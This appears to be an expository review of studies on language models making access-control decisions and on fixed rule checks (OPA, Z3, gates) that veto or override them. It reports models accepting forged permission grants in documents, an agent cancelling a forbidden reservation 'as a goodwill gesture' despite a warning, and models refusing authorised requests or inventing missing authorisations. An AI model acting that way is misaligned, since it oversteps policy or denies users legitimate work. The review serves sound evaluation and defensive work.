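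Jing and colleagues tested models on 160 of these versions. GPT-OSS Safeguard and Qwen3.5-27B with written reasoning both decided all 160 correctly. Qwen3.5-9B made six false approvals and 15 false denials. Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. It screens for harmful content, and an unauthorised payment to a supplier contains none.

GPT-OSS Safeguard's perfect score is surprising given its 174 false denials on the OpenFGA and Cedar requests. The two tests differ in several ways, but a model that applies plain-language policies reliably can evidently still fail on formal ones. Someone choosing a model would need to test it on policies in the form it will receive.

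#### When a block is not a denial

In these scenarios, the enforcement point carries out an operation only if it receives a readable approval, so it blocks the operation if the model refuses or gives a malformed answer.

Jing and colleagues asked models for the decision in different formats. In the structured format, the model had to list each policy requirement, its finding and the supporting evidence as JSON. Without written reasoning beforehand, Qwen3.5-9B gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of the 160 requests in three runs, and Qwen3.5-27B gave none on 48 to 50.

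In another run of Qwen3.5-9B with the structured format, the enforcement point blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but the model had refused only 22 of them. Its answers to the other 58 were unusable, nearly always because of a syntax error in the list of evidence. The same fault blocked 67 lawful operations, and only ten lawful ones went ahead.

The researchers then forced the model's output to fit the JSON format during generation. Every answer became usable, and in the comparable run 71 lawful operations went ahead and no forbidden ones did. The new format also changed some decisions. The model refused a 75-dollar refund by Leah, who held an active delegation for refunds up to 100 dollars, although it had allowed the refund when it only had to give a one-word decision. Three further runs with the new format led to six, zero and three false approvals.

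Evaluating a policy engine by counting blocked requests can lead to the same mistake. If the model's answers are often malformed, the system will block many forbidden requests before the engine has any effect. An override could still allow some lawful requests that would otherwise be blocked, because it doesn't need a readable answer from the model when the rules decide the request.

#### Agents that carry out the request themselves

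Siu and colleagues used the same kind of paired situations to test agents in April and May 2026. In a typical pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and do what it says, and the memo asks for a client list. A verified colleague wrote the memo in one situation, and an outsider wrote it in the other. When the ten models received no information about authorship or users' permissions, their input was identical in both situations. They carried out the request in both situations in 55% of pairs and handled both correctly in 5.8%, which required responding differently to the same input.

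When given information about authors and permissions, the models refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%, but completed barely more of the authorised ones. Individual models had opposite problems. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, MiMo v2.5 Pro and GLM 5.1 refused 98% to 100% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. A veto by the policy engine would therefore prevent many of Grok 4.20's errors and almost none of GPT-5.4's.

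Siu and colleagues examined 500 cases in which a model failed to do something authorised. In 22% of them, the model refused because the material was sensitive, giving reasons such as "this is HR data" without mentioning a missing permission. In another 12%, it claimed that an authorisation was missing, although nothing in the system indicated that. In these cases, the models judged how risky the request seemed instead of whether the user had permission. Some of the other failures were technical. When the models had full information, 15% of their failures on authorised requests came from reaching the test's limit of five turns.

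The models were less easily fooled by forged permissions. When a document contained a false author label or a false grant of permission, the models followed it in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted nine of 15 false grants. A policy engine that takes permissions from the session rather than the document would ignore all the false labels and grants.

### Models trained on the rules

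A model trained further on an organisation's own policy may still need a check, even if its reported accuracy is high. *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) reports 98.5% accuracy for Mistral 7B after training on invented requests to a homework system, compared with 58.5% for attribute-based rules and 14.5% for role-based ones. The system has seven rules. For example, anyone may upload homework, but nobody may grade it until it has had two reviews.

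A program that applied these seven rules produced the correct answers, so written rules could have decided every request. The attribute-based comparison scored badly only because of how Zisad set it up. It got every grading request wrong, although a condition such as `input.resource.review_count >= 2` would have decided them correctly.

The model may also have learned much less than seven rules. The role-based comparison was right on all uploads, 7.9% of requests to replace homework and none of the requests for the other five actions. A system that allowed everything would get these scores if nearly all the lawful requests were uploads. Suppose the test had 200 requests: 26 uploads, three lawful replacements and 171 forbidden requests. A program that allowed uploads and refused everything else would then be 98.5% accurate, and it would match Zisad's precision, recall and F1 to the last decimal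 as well. The seven printed examples fit this pattern, since the model allows the upload and refuses the other six requests. The examples also leave out facts that the rules depend on, such as the number of reviews.

The scores therefore give no evidence that the model could recognise a lawful submission, review or grade. A test with both lawful and forbidden requests for every action, like the paired scenarios in AuthorizationPairs, would have shown whether it could.

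Klisura and colleagues provide better evidence about training, because they tested their models on a second set of databases, BIRD. In October 2025, Mistral 7B, trained on Spider's roles and permissions, had a refusal score of 0.93 on new Spider requests but only 0.66 on BIRD. An organisation that changes its policy may see a similar drop until it retrains the model, whereas an engine applies a new rule as soon as someone loads it.

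### Requests that no written rule decides

All the benchmarks described so far have a policy that determines the answer, but the 2025 smartphone study by Groschupp and colleagues mostly does not. Its 307 participants each wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences before deciding on any app permissions. Of the six models tested without these statements, GPT-4.1 matched the participants' majority decision in 86% of tasks, and DeepSeek-V3 matched it least often, in 75%.

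Written rules could have helped with some of the clear cases. All six models allowed the six requests that an app needed to do what the user had just asked. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 denied all six requests with no apparent need, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each allowed three. Some models accepted plausible excuses, such as a booking app's claim that it needed the user's location because it was a location-based service. A rule that tied location access to particular functions could have blocked that request.

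More than three quarters of participants agreed on only four of the 15 tasks that depended on preference, so the majority decision is a poor guide to what any one person wants. Giving GPT-4o a participant's privacy statement raised its agreement with individual decisions slightly, from 66.5% to 70.4%, but lowered it for some people, by 33 percentage points in the worst case. Some of those people had written strict statements and then made permissive choices, or the reverse. An engine that enforced the statement as a rule would also have contradicted their choices, and more consistently.

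When participants reconsidered the 611 cases in which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, they accepted its choice in about half and rejected it in 42%. They accepted it more often when they had allowed access and the model had refused it (60%) than when they had refused access and the model had allowed it (27%). However, they read the model's explanation before reconsidering, so Groschupp and colleagues could not tell whether participants accepted a decision because it was good or because the explanation was persuasive.

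With no rule to check against, the system can pass doubtful cases to the user. Groschupp and colleagues simulated this using GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers. When they accepted approvals only at 100% confidence and denials at 50% or more, the model never allowed anything the user had denied. It decided 64% of the requests, and in 30% of those it refused access the user had granted. They chose the thresholds using the same decisions on which they measured the results, so new users might see false approvals.

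*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that predicts people's permission choices for agents that share their data. It combines a language model with other users' choices. Its predictions were right 66.9% of the time for people with no recorded history, and having one to four of a person's earlier decisions raised accuracy by 10.8%. Its highest-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time.

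## Systems in which fixed rules check the model's verdict

Researchers have to compare a system's decisions with and without a check to measure what the check contributes. LACE, the smart-home system that Cheng and colleagues presented in May 2025, passes the model's verdicts to OPA, but its published results include no run without OPA. An October 2025 paper on a data-access controller from the University of Arkansas at Little Rock compares decisions before and after the check, but for only 14 requests.

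### How LACE writes its rules

A homeowner types a policy in plain English, and a model turns it into JSON with five fields: subject, resource, action, effect and conditions. For example, if the homeowner writes that children can watch television only between 18:00 and 20:00 at weekends, the model produces a rule that allows `children` to `watch` the `television` if the time is between those hours and the day is Saturday or Sunday.

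LACE then checks the rule against the original sentence. It turns the JSON back into English with a fixed template and uses a second model to determine whether the two sentences mean the same thing. Cheng and colleagues chose this over comparing word similarity because a sentence and its negation can differ by a single "not".

Next, LACE looks for conflicts between rules with Z3, a solver that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. With S, R, A, E and C standing for the five fields, two rules contradict each other if:

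```text
S1 ∩ S2 ≠ ∅,  R1 ∩ R2 ≠ ∅,  A1 ∩ A2 ≠ ∅,  E1 ≠ E2,  and C1 ∧ C2 can be true
```

In words, the rules share at least one subject, resource and action, one allows what the other denies, and both can apply at the same time. LACE also reports a rule as redundant if it is wholly covered by another rule with the same effect, and reports an inconsistency if two overlapping rules have the same effect but can never apply together. The inconsistency test flags harmless pairs, such as one rule that lets guests use a smart plug on Saturday and another that lets them use it on Sunday.

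The solver can only use information that someone has encoded. For example, Cheng and colleagues describe one rule that lets a family member use the home's multimedia devices on Monday and another that bars the same person from the television on weekdays. Z3 finds the contradiction only if its input also states that a television is a multimedia device and that Monday is a weekday.

The television rule for children has a less obvious problem. The homeowner wrote "only", but the generated rule allows television at certain times without forbidding it at others. This makes no difference if the system refuses everything that no rule allows. But suppose another rule lets the whole family use every multimedia device at any time. By LACE's definitions, the two rules don't contradict each other, because both allow access. The television rule counts as redundant, and a homeowner who deleted it for that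 reason would remove the restriction altogether.

Four models wrote correct rules for 96% to 99% of the descriptions they received, and all four reached 100% after verification. These scores measure whether a rule matches the homeowner's description, not whether OPA can evaluate the rule or whether the description expressed what the homeowner wanted.

### How LACE decides a request

LACE writes each request as a sentence and converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It compares this embedding with the stored embedding of every rule and retrieves the closest rules.

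Cheng and colleagues intend simple requests to go to an ordinary rule engine at this point. A model receives each of the other requests with the retrieved rules. It is prompted to verify who is asking, go through each rule, judge any vague conditions and give a decision with a reason. The model must then review its decision against the rules and correct it if necessary.

OPA receives the model's decision, the original request and the same retrieved rules, and evaluates the request again. If OPA's decision differs from the model's, LACE either rejects the model's answer or sends the model a new prompt. It also logs the mismatch so that developers can improve the prompt or train the model further.

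Rejecting an approval blocks the request, but rejecting a refusal could mean either that the request goes ahead or that it stays blocked. The description therefore fits both an override and a veto.

### How accurate LACE was

Cheng and colleagues collected 500 rules. An existing dataset supplied 300, and language models generated the other 200, which were about smart devices. They then matched 1,000 requests with the rules that applied to each, and people labelled every request as allowed or denied. They tested six models in two ways. In the decision test, the model received the rules that applied to the request, while in the end-to-end test LACE had to retrieve them first.

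| Model | Decision step | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 86% |
| Qwen-turbo | 86% | 77% |
| Qwen-plus | 86% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59% | 57% |

All six models are old by the standards of late 2026. Their scores are also less impressive than they look, because one of the two answers was much more common than the other. Cheng and colleagues report precision, the share of a model's answers of one kind that were right, and recall, the share of the requests of that kind that it found. Together with accuracy, these fix how common that kind of request was:

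```text
share = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)
```

In the decision test, DeepSeek-V3 had an error rate of 0.12, a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.85, which together imply that about 27% of the requests were positive cases (0.12 / 0.449). A program that always gave the more common answer would therefore score about 73%, slightly more than Llama 3.3 70B and far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same calculation gives 45% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so its scores can't come from the same mix of requests as DeepSeek-V3's. Perhaps the researchers left out answers they couldn't use.

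DeepSeek-V3's 120 or so errors work out as either about 80 false approvals and 40 false denials, or the reverse. It is unclear which, because Cheng and colleagues don't say whether their precision refers to allowed or denied requests.

The four embedding models tested retrieved the right rules for 86%, 86%, 79% and 70% of requests. But a retrieval failure doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If LACE retrieves no rule that allows a request, the model may refuse it, and refusal may be correct anyway. This could explain why DeepSeek-V3 lost only two points end to end, although Qwen-plus lost 12.

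### What OPA can have added

Cheng and colleagues don't report how often OPA contradicted the model, although LACE's logs should contain this information. They also don't report the model's first answers separately from the answers after OPA's check.

The end-to-end scores show that OPA can't have settled most of the requests on which the models differed. The version of LACE with Qwen-plus scored 12 points lower than the version with DeepSeek-V3, whereas all six versions would have scored the same if OPA had settled every request. The model therefore determined whether the final decision was right on at least 12% of requests. OPA may have had no definite answer on those requests, or the model may have repeated its mistake when LACE queried it again. It is also possible that the scores exclude OPA's checks.

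OPA also can't catch a retrieval failure, because it uses the rules that LACE retrieved for the model. Suppose a homeowner has a general rule letting guests unlock the front door and an exception barring them after 10 pm. If LACE retrieves the general rule but not the exception, the model and OPA both allow a guest to unlock the door at 11 pm, and the matching results would look like confirmation that the decision was correct.

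A designer could avoid it by giving OPA all 500 rules, which is a small number for a policy engine. But OPA compares names exactly, so a request about the "front door" wouldn't match a rule about the "smart lock" unless someone had written down that they are the same thing. LACE uses embeddings so that nobody has to write down these matches.

The conditions in the rules are a further obstacle. The television rule has conditions that convert easily into Rego, such as `time >= 18:00`. The five rules that Cheng and colleagues print as typical output do not:

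| What the rule allows | Condition, as generated | What OPA would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowners control switches remotely | "authenticate before changes outside of business hours" | The business hours and a login record |
| Guests operate smart plugs | "within designated time slots approved by the homeowner" | The list of time slots |
| Children under 16 change a speaker's volume | "parental consent between 7 AM and 9 PM" | A record of consent, and a decision on what the hours refer to |
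| Family members adjust the air conditioning | "significant temperature changes require admin approval" | A number of degrees and a record of approvals |
| Visitors receive doorbell codes | "valid only for specific visitation hours" | The hours |

Rules like these can pass LACE's verification, since they may match the homeowner's sentences. But without the missing data, OPA either returns no answer or refuses by default, and a default refusal would contradict the model even when the model was right to approve. If the model supplies the data itself, for example by deciding that four degrees is "significant", OPA can only repeat the model's judgement. The solver has a similar limitation, because it can treat a phrase such as "specific visitation hours" only as a label with no known meaning.

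LACE's results are thus evidence about language models that work from retrieved rules. Measuring OPA's contribution would require applying it to the model's stored answers and counting the decisions it corrected and the correct ones it made wrong.

### A data-access controller with ten gates

The Arkansas researchers made almost exactly this comparison in *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a controller that handles employees' requests to use their organisation's data. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, receives the written policies and descriptions of the data but never the data itself. It can approve a request, deny it or approve it on a condition, such as first replacing customers' names with codes.

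The model works through six stages. In the first five, it extracts the purpose of the request, checks the user's role and clearance, determines how sensitive the data is, tests whether there is a business need, and identifies the relevant regulations. In the sixth, it weighs these findings and decides. Before the sixth stage, the controller applies ten fixed conditions, or gates, any one of which is enough to deny the request. The gates act like the fixed denials a policy author could write in Rego, although they do not run in OPA.

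| The gate denies the request if | A source that could settle it |
|---|---|
| The requester's identity or role is missing | The login system and staff directory |
| The request states no purpose | A reading of the request |
| It breaks the separation of duties, which keeps one person from controlling two sensitive steps | Records of roles and earlier steps |
| It concerns restricted financial data and the requester has no clearance | The data's label and the clearance record |
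| It shares data outside the organisation without an agreement | The recipient's name and a register of agreements |
| It sends data across a border without the data protection officer's approval | The destination and a record of approvals |
| It uses personal data to build a model without protecting it | The data's label and the intended use |
| It keeps data for longer than policy allows | The period requested |
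| It uses an outside processor without a processing agreement | The processor's name and a register of agreements |
| No relevant policy exists | A search of the policies |

Al Mandalawi and colleagues tested the controller on 14 invented requests. The correct decision was approval for four, denial for five and conditional approval for five. The model alone decided ten correctly. They then applied the gates to the same results without running the model again, which raised the number of correct decisions to 13. The gates turned three conditional approvals into denials and changed nothing else.

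The three requests were a vague request for broad customer data, a request by someone without clearance for profit margins, and a request to share data with a third party without an agreement. Each matches one of the gates almost word for word, so the comparison shows that the gates block the situations they describe. It does not show how often a real organisation would receive such requests or how many harmful requests would match none of the gates.

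The figures are also imprecise because there were so few requests. Al Mandalawi and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 45% to 88% before the gates and 69% to 99% after them. If the gates were as likely to spoil a decision as to correct it, all three changes would be corrections one time in eight. The gates wrongly denied none of the nine requests that deserved full or conditional approval, but this result is compatible with a true wrongful-denial rate of nearly 30%. The controller's decision varied on one of the 14 requests across five repeated runs.

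The model's remaining error was to approve a request for historical sales trends outright when it should have attached conditions. No gate applied, and none could have corrected the decision, because gates can only deny requests. Al Mandalawi and colleagues contradict themselves on this case, since a later processing step changes the approval to a conditional one in their list of examples, but they still count it as an outright approval in the final score. If they had counted the changed decision, the controller would have scored 14 out of 14.

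### How serious the corrected errors were

Al Mandalawi and colleagues also report that false approvals fell from three to zero among the five requests that the controller had to deny. Those three were conditional approvals, but their own formula for false approvals counts only outright approvals. By that formula, the number was zero both before and after the gates, because the model had approved none of the five outright.

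Whether a conditional approval does harm depends on the condition and who enforces it. Suppose the model approves sharing data with a third party once that party signs an agreement. The approval is close to a denial with an explanation if the system withholds the data until then, but it is effectively a false approval if the system releases the data and only records the condition.

The experts who assessed the decisions seem to have taken the milder view. They checked whether each decision, together with its conditions, met governance standards, and passed all 14 of the model's original decisions, including the three that the gates later overturned.

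The design also leaves unclear when a request should be denied and when it should be approved with conditions. In an example from Al Mandalawi and colleagues, an analyst requests a table of transactions to predict which customers will leave. The table contains personal data, and the controller approves the request on condition that someone replaces the personal details with codes. But one of the ten gates denies any request to build a model from unprotected personal data. Whether that gate applies depends on whether the data must already be protected or can be protected later, so anyone implementing the gates would have to settle this first.

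### Gates that depend on the model's reading

The gates are fixed, but according to the published algorithm they operate on the output of the model's first five stages. If the model labels a salary table as harmless, the clearance gate does not trigger. If the model treats "for analytics" as a sufficient purpose, the gate for missing purposes lets the request through.

This limits what the three corrections can show. A gate can act only if the stages have already registered that the purpose, the clearance or the agreement was missing. In these cases the model had identified what was missing but was too lenient about it, and a fixed rule is well suited to correcting that kind of error. The test contains no case in which a gate caught a factual error by the model.

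For eight or nine of the gates, the organisation could instead take at least some of the facts from its own records. Ndebugre did this in BACGuard and concludes that the main contribution of its check on requests was recovering the facts, not a new way of deciding. Only the stated purpose clearly requires a person or a model to read the request.

A system can also keep rules separate from a model's judgement by applying them directly to the proposed action. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines 174 rules that search the text of an agent's proposed action for patterns and take no input from the four models that judge the same action. A misleading description of the action can still make the rules and the models fail together, because they all receive it.

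At the other extreme, *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies on nine model-based agents for nearly every part of an access decision. The agent called the "policy engine" is a language model that coordinates the others. The agents for identity, certificates and threats can each deny a request outright. If none of them does, five more agents assess matters such as compliance and recent activity, and a fixed formula combines the agents' trust scores, weighted by their confidence. The system allows the request if the total reaches a threshold for that part of the network.

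Roy and colleagues report 95.0% accuracy and argue that a single compromised agent could block access but never grant it alone. This is a reasonable defence against one faulty agent, but a weaker one against a mistake that several agents share, such as a wrong staff record. The formula can't serve as an independent check because every score it adds up comes from a model, and the same wrong scores will always produce the same wrong answer.

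### Counting corrections and new mistakes

No one appears to have published a count of disagreements between a model's access decisions and those of OPA or Cedar in a working system. The benchmark by Jing and colleagues comes closest, but it counts every disagreement with OpenFGA or Cedar as a mistake by the model, although in practice the rules may be wrong.

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) counted both kinds of mistake in *Policy-as-Skill*. They studied questions about company policy rather than access requests, and wrote their own fixed controller instead of using OPA. They gave a small open model, Gemma 4, 600 questions with relevant passages from invented or simplified policies. The controller then examined the same passages and could replace the model's answer. The correct answer was always "not allowed", "allowed under conditions" or "needs human review".

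It overrode the model's answer on 401 of the 600 questions. In 181 cases it corrected the model, in 137 it replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and in the other 83 both answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 61.2%. A count of disagreements alone, such as the one in LACE's logs, would not have shown that more than half of these interventions failed to produce a right answer.

The results also varied greatly by type of question:

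| Type of question (150 each) | Model alone | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Do these policies conflict? | 40.7% | 100% |
| Does this comply? | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| What does the policy say? | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| How risky is this? | 70.7% | 47.3% |

The correct answer to all 150 conflict questions was that a person should review the case, so a controller that always asked for review would also have scored 100%. When these questions are excluded, the controller lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues had studied earlier results on the same questions while developing the system, which would normally raise the controller's score. They recommend using fixed rules only where a policy is explicit, such as an outright ban, and leaving questions of interpretation to the model and human reviewers.

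Researchers at a bank's laboratory found a much larger gain. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B 300 invented banking cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts. The model decided 42.2% of cases correctly with the policy only in its prompt, and the system decided 90.9% correctly when a set of fixed controls was added around the model.

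Eight of these controls were gates. Seven acted before the model saw the case, for example by declining anything with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9. The eighth checked the model's decision and postponed or escalated the case if too much information was missing. The gates decided 32.7% of cases, so they can have raised accuracy by at most 32.7 percentage points, even if the model alone would have been wrong on all of them. Accuracy rose by 48.7 points, so at least 16 points must have come from the other changes, which included making the model produce three candidate decisions and rejecting thinly argued ones. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González also tested the system with single controls switched off, but they give no accuracy figures for those runs, so the gates' exact share of the improvement is unknown.

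A fixed scoring program produced the correct answers in this test, using risk scores, flags and completeness, as the gates do. This favours the gates, much as an answer key from Cedar favours Cedar. When the researchers removed some of the information from each case, accuracy with the controls fell to 38.8%, not far above the model's 33.1% without them.

The gates did not affect how the model handled the cases they left to it. When de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González reordered each case's details and softened the language about risk without changing any numbers, 33.3% of decisions changed under the prompt alone and 26.0% with the controls. Rewording can't alter a gate's decision, so all of the changes with the controls came from the two thirds of cases that the model still decided, and about 39% of those decisions changed.

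## Controlled experiments with rule checks before an agent acts

When an agent cancels a customer's flight, the call it sends to the booking system is in effect a decision that the policy allows the cancellation, even if the agent never states a verdict or considers the policy. A fixed rule can check that call before the booking system carries it out. Researchers can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the rule, and any difference beyond chance is the effect of the check.

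Most of these experiments use the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer and another plays the service agent. The agent has the airline's written policy and tools to look up, book, change and cancel reservations. After each conversation, a program compares the database with its expected state. The agent must apply much of the policy itself because the tools don't enforce it. The cancellation tool, for example, confirms that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids the cancellation.

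### Four gates in a simulated airline

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) placed four small programs, called gates, between the agent and the database. Each gate works like a rule in a policy engine, although the study did not use OPA. The gate receives the proposed call and the current data, then allows or rejects the call without changing any data or using a model. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead.

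| Gate | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a reservation that does not qualify under the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown |
| Baggage | Baggage changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy |
| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers |
| Read before write | Any change to a record that the agent has not looked up |

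The main agent was GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4.1 simulated the customer. Reddy and colleagues ran each of the 50 tasks five times without the gates and five times with them, then repeated the comparison with 15 new runs per task. They also tested GPT-5.2 as the agent, but did not repeat that test.

| Agent | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
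| GPT-4o-mini | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 153 of 250 (61.2%) | 179 of 250 (71.6%) | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The repeat shows that the gain for GPT-4o-mini was not due to luck in a few conversations, but hardly narrowed the interval, because much of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks. The interval for GPT-5.2 almost reaches zero, and Reddy and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive.

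Without the gates, 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error, so neither the agent nor an operator would have had any sign of a problem. The gates also made success more consistent. GPT-4o-mini completed 13 of the 50 tasks in all five runs with them, and four without them. Matveev (2026), in *Policy as Code*, reports a similar gain in consistency for an in-car assistant with rules built into its tools, but that agent also differed from the baseline in other ways.

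If the gates caused the gain, it should appear in the tasks where they rejected a call. In the 26 tasks where this happened with GPT-4o-mini, its success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 33.3% to 66.7% in the 18 tasks where a gate rejected a call and fell slightly in the rest, from 76.9% to 74.4%.

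### How often each gate was right

Reddy and colleagues compared the rejected calls with the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a block as right if the call was absent from the reference solution, and as wrong otherwise. This audit included a fifth gate, on basic economy tickets, which they had left out of the main test. They also removed each of the five gates in turn and measured the change in success.

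| Gate | Blocks | Right | Wrong | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. It always returned the same answer for the same call and data, so repeated runs could not have exposed the fault. It was also one of the four gates in the main test, so the 12.4-point gain there already accounts for any harm it did.

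The cancellation gate's perfect score also needs careful interpretation, because the audit measures agreement with the reference solutions and not strictly with the policy. A reference solution may omit a cancellation that the policy would have allowed because the customer never wanted it. The audit would still count a block on that call as right.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the 12-point gain. The number of correct blocks supports this, but the removal test supports it only weakly. If they are right, removing the gate should lower success by about 12 points, unless other gates block many of the same calls. It lowered success by two points. Removing the passenger gate raised success by four points, although all nine of its blocks were correct. Differences of this size may be mostly due to chance.

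### What the agent does after a block

In one task, the customer gives a false time to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, agents using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 handled this correctly in all 16 runs. Without them, no version of the agent succeeded more than once in 16. The gate takes its facts from the database, so the customer's claim does not affect its decision. Reddy and colleagues argue that a firmer prompt could not have helped here, because the agent had the facts wrong, not the rule. They did not test whether firmer prompts would prevent the other violations.

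Correctly blocking an action does not guarantee a correct outcome. In another task, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly triggered the same gate instead of finding a plan that complied with the policy, and it failed all five runs. The gate kept the forbidden change out of the database, but the customer did not get the right result.

The gates also lowered GPT-5.2's performance in three of the tasks where they rejected a call. Reddy and colleagues chose the four gates using results from GPT-4o-mini, and they warn that gates tuned on one model may block too much when used with another.

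### The block and the explanation

Because a rejected agent is told which rule it broke, some of the gain could come from the explanation rather than from blocking the action. Reddy and colleagues did not separate these effects. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, came closer to separating them on the same airline tasks. They had a model turn the policy into 16 rules, then varied how they gave those rules to the agent, Qwen3-235B. The table shows the results of 100 conversations per version.

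| How the rules reached the agent | Tasks completed | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Only through the policy document | 39% | 26 |
| A list of what the rules currently forbid, shown after look-ups and changes | 52% | 4 |
| A warning that the agent could override by repeating the call | 49% | 8 |
| A block | 54% | 0 |

The success rates of the last three versions are too close to rank. Telling the agent how the rules applied to the reservation may therefore account for most of the extra completed tasks. Only the blocking version prevented every change the rules forbade. In one conversation with the overridable warning, the customer claimed that a colleague had already promised a cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the reservation did not qualify but cancelled it "as a goodwill gesture".

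The same block made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which completed 73.0% of tasks without it and 75.5% with it. This model made wrong changes in 57 of 200 conversations, but the rules could have caught a violation in only seven. Most of its errors were wrong details in changes the policy allowed, such as the wrong flight or payment method. Counted by conversation, the same rules covered at most 12% of errors for Qwen3.6-35B and at most 44% for Qwen3-235B. This coverage is c in the veto formula.

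Size does not explain the difference. Qwen3.5-9B, which is smaller still, broke a rule in only three of 100 conversations. Zhang and colleagues had decided before running this model that they would test the block on it only if the rules could catch a violation in at least 15% of its conversations, so they skipped that test. A designer could likewise check a set of rules against recorded conversations to learn, with little effort, how many of an agent's errors the rules could catch.

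### Scores that reward refusal

The airline tasks favour checks that refuse often. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, the right outcome in 24 of the 50 tasks is to change nothing, so a check that blocked every change could score up to 48%. GPT-4o-mini scored less than that with its gates. Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.2 both scored above 48% with their checks, so they must have made some correct changes.

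Yu and colleagues, whose compiler turns written policies into rules, also tested their rules on τ²-bench, using the airline tasks and a set of retail tasks, in which the agent handles a shop's orders. They counted the changes the agents made, and measured violations with separate handwritten rules to avoid grading the compiled rules against themselves.

| Service and agent | Changes made | Share that broke a rule | Tasks completed |
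|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma 4 26B | 353 → 116 | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Airline, Llama 3.3 70B | 413 → 28 | 86.9% → 7.1% | 22.8% → 46.8% |
| Retail, Gemma 4 26B | 611 → 582 | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |

Each cell shows the result without the check before the arrow and with the check after it. Gemma's average gain on the airline tasks could be due to chance, but Llama's could not.

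With the check, Llama succeeded twice as often, in 117 of 250 conversations, but it almost stopped making changes and made only 28 in total. At least 89 of the successes therefore came from conversations in which it changed nothing. Refusing was correct in those conversations, so the improvement is real, but it gives little evidence that an agent under this check can still do the work customers are entitled to.

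The retail tasks are a better test of that. Reddy and colleagues used eight of them as a control, because the shop's tools already reject many forbidden changes and a gate would mostly duplicate those checks. As they expected, the gates did not help. Successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, a difference that could be chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that made one gate block corrected retries the tool would have accepted.

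A rule check can reduce violations even when the success score barely changes. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, the agent succeeded about as often with the check as without it and made nearly as many changes, but far fewer of those changes broke a rule. Most of the changes the check blocked were ones the customer had not confirmed, which the benchmark's score does not reliably detect. Without the check, 52 of the 239 successful conversations contained a violation, compared with 11 of 229 with it.

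The size of that improvement depends on how one reads the policy. For their main figures, Yu and colleagues read it as requiring a separate confirmation for every change, and the share of retail changes that broke a rule fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the drop is from 13.6% to 5.3%.

### A solver as the check

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) checked an agent's airline tool calls with Z3, the solver that LACE uses to find conflicts between rules. They first translated the policy into logical conditions. When the agent proposes a call, GPT-4o reads the conversation and fills in the values that the conditions need, such as whether the customer has insurance. Z3 then checks whether any choice of the remaining values would make the call comply with the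 policy. If so, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives the conflicting conditions and can revise its plan up to three times.

In this design, if a fact is missing, Z3 can assign it any value that makes the call permitted, which is the opposite of default deny. Loosely written conditions also make the check more permissive. One early translation stated that a customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking but did not rule out later cancellations, so Z3 allowed those too.

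Winston and colleagues ran the 50 tasks four times with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. With the solver, the share of the agent's changes that were invalid fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. The agent with the solver was only slightly more successful overall, but it was more consistent. When a task counted only if all four runs succeeded, its score fell by 26%, compared with 40% for the agent without the solver.

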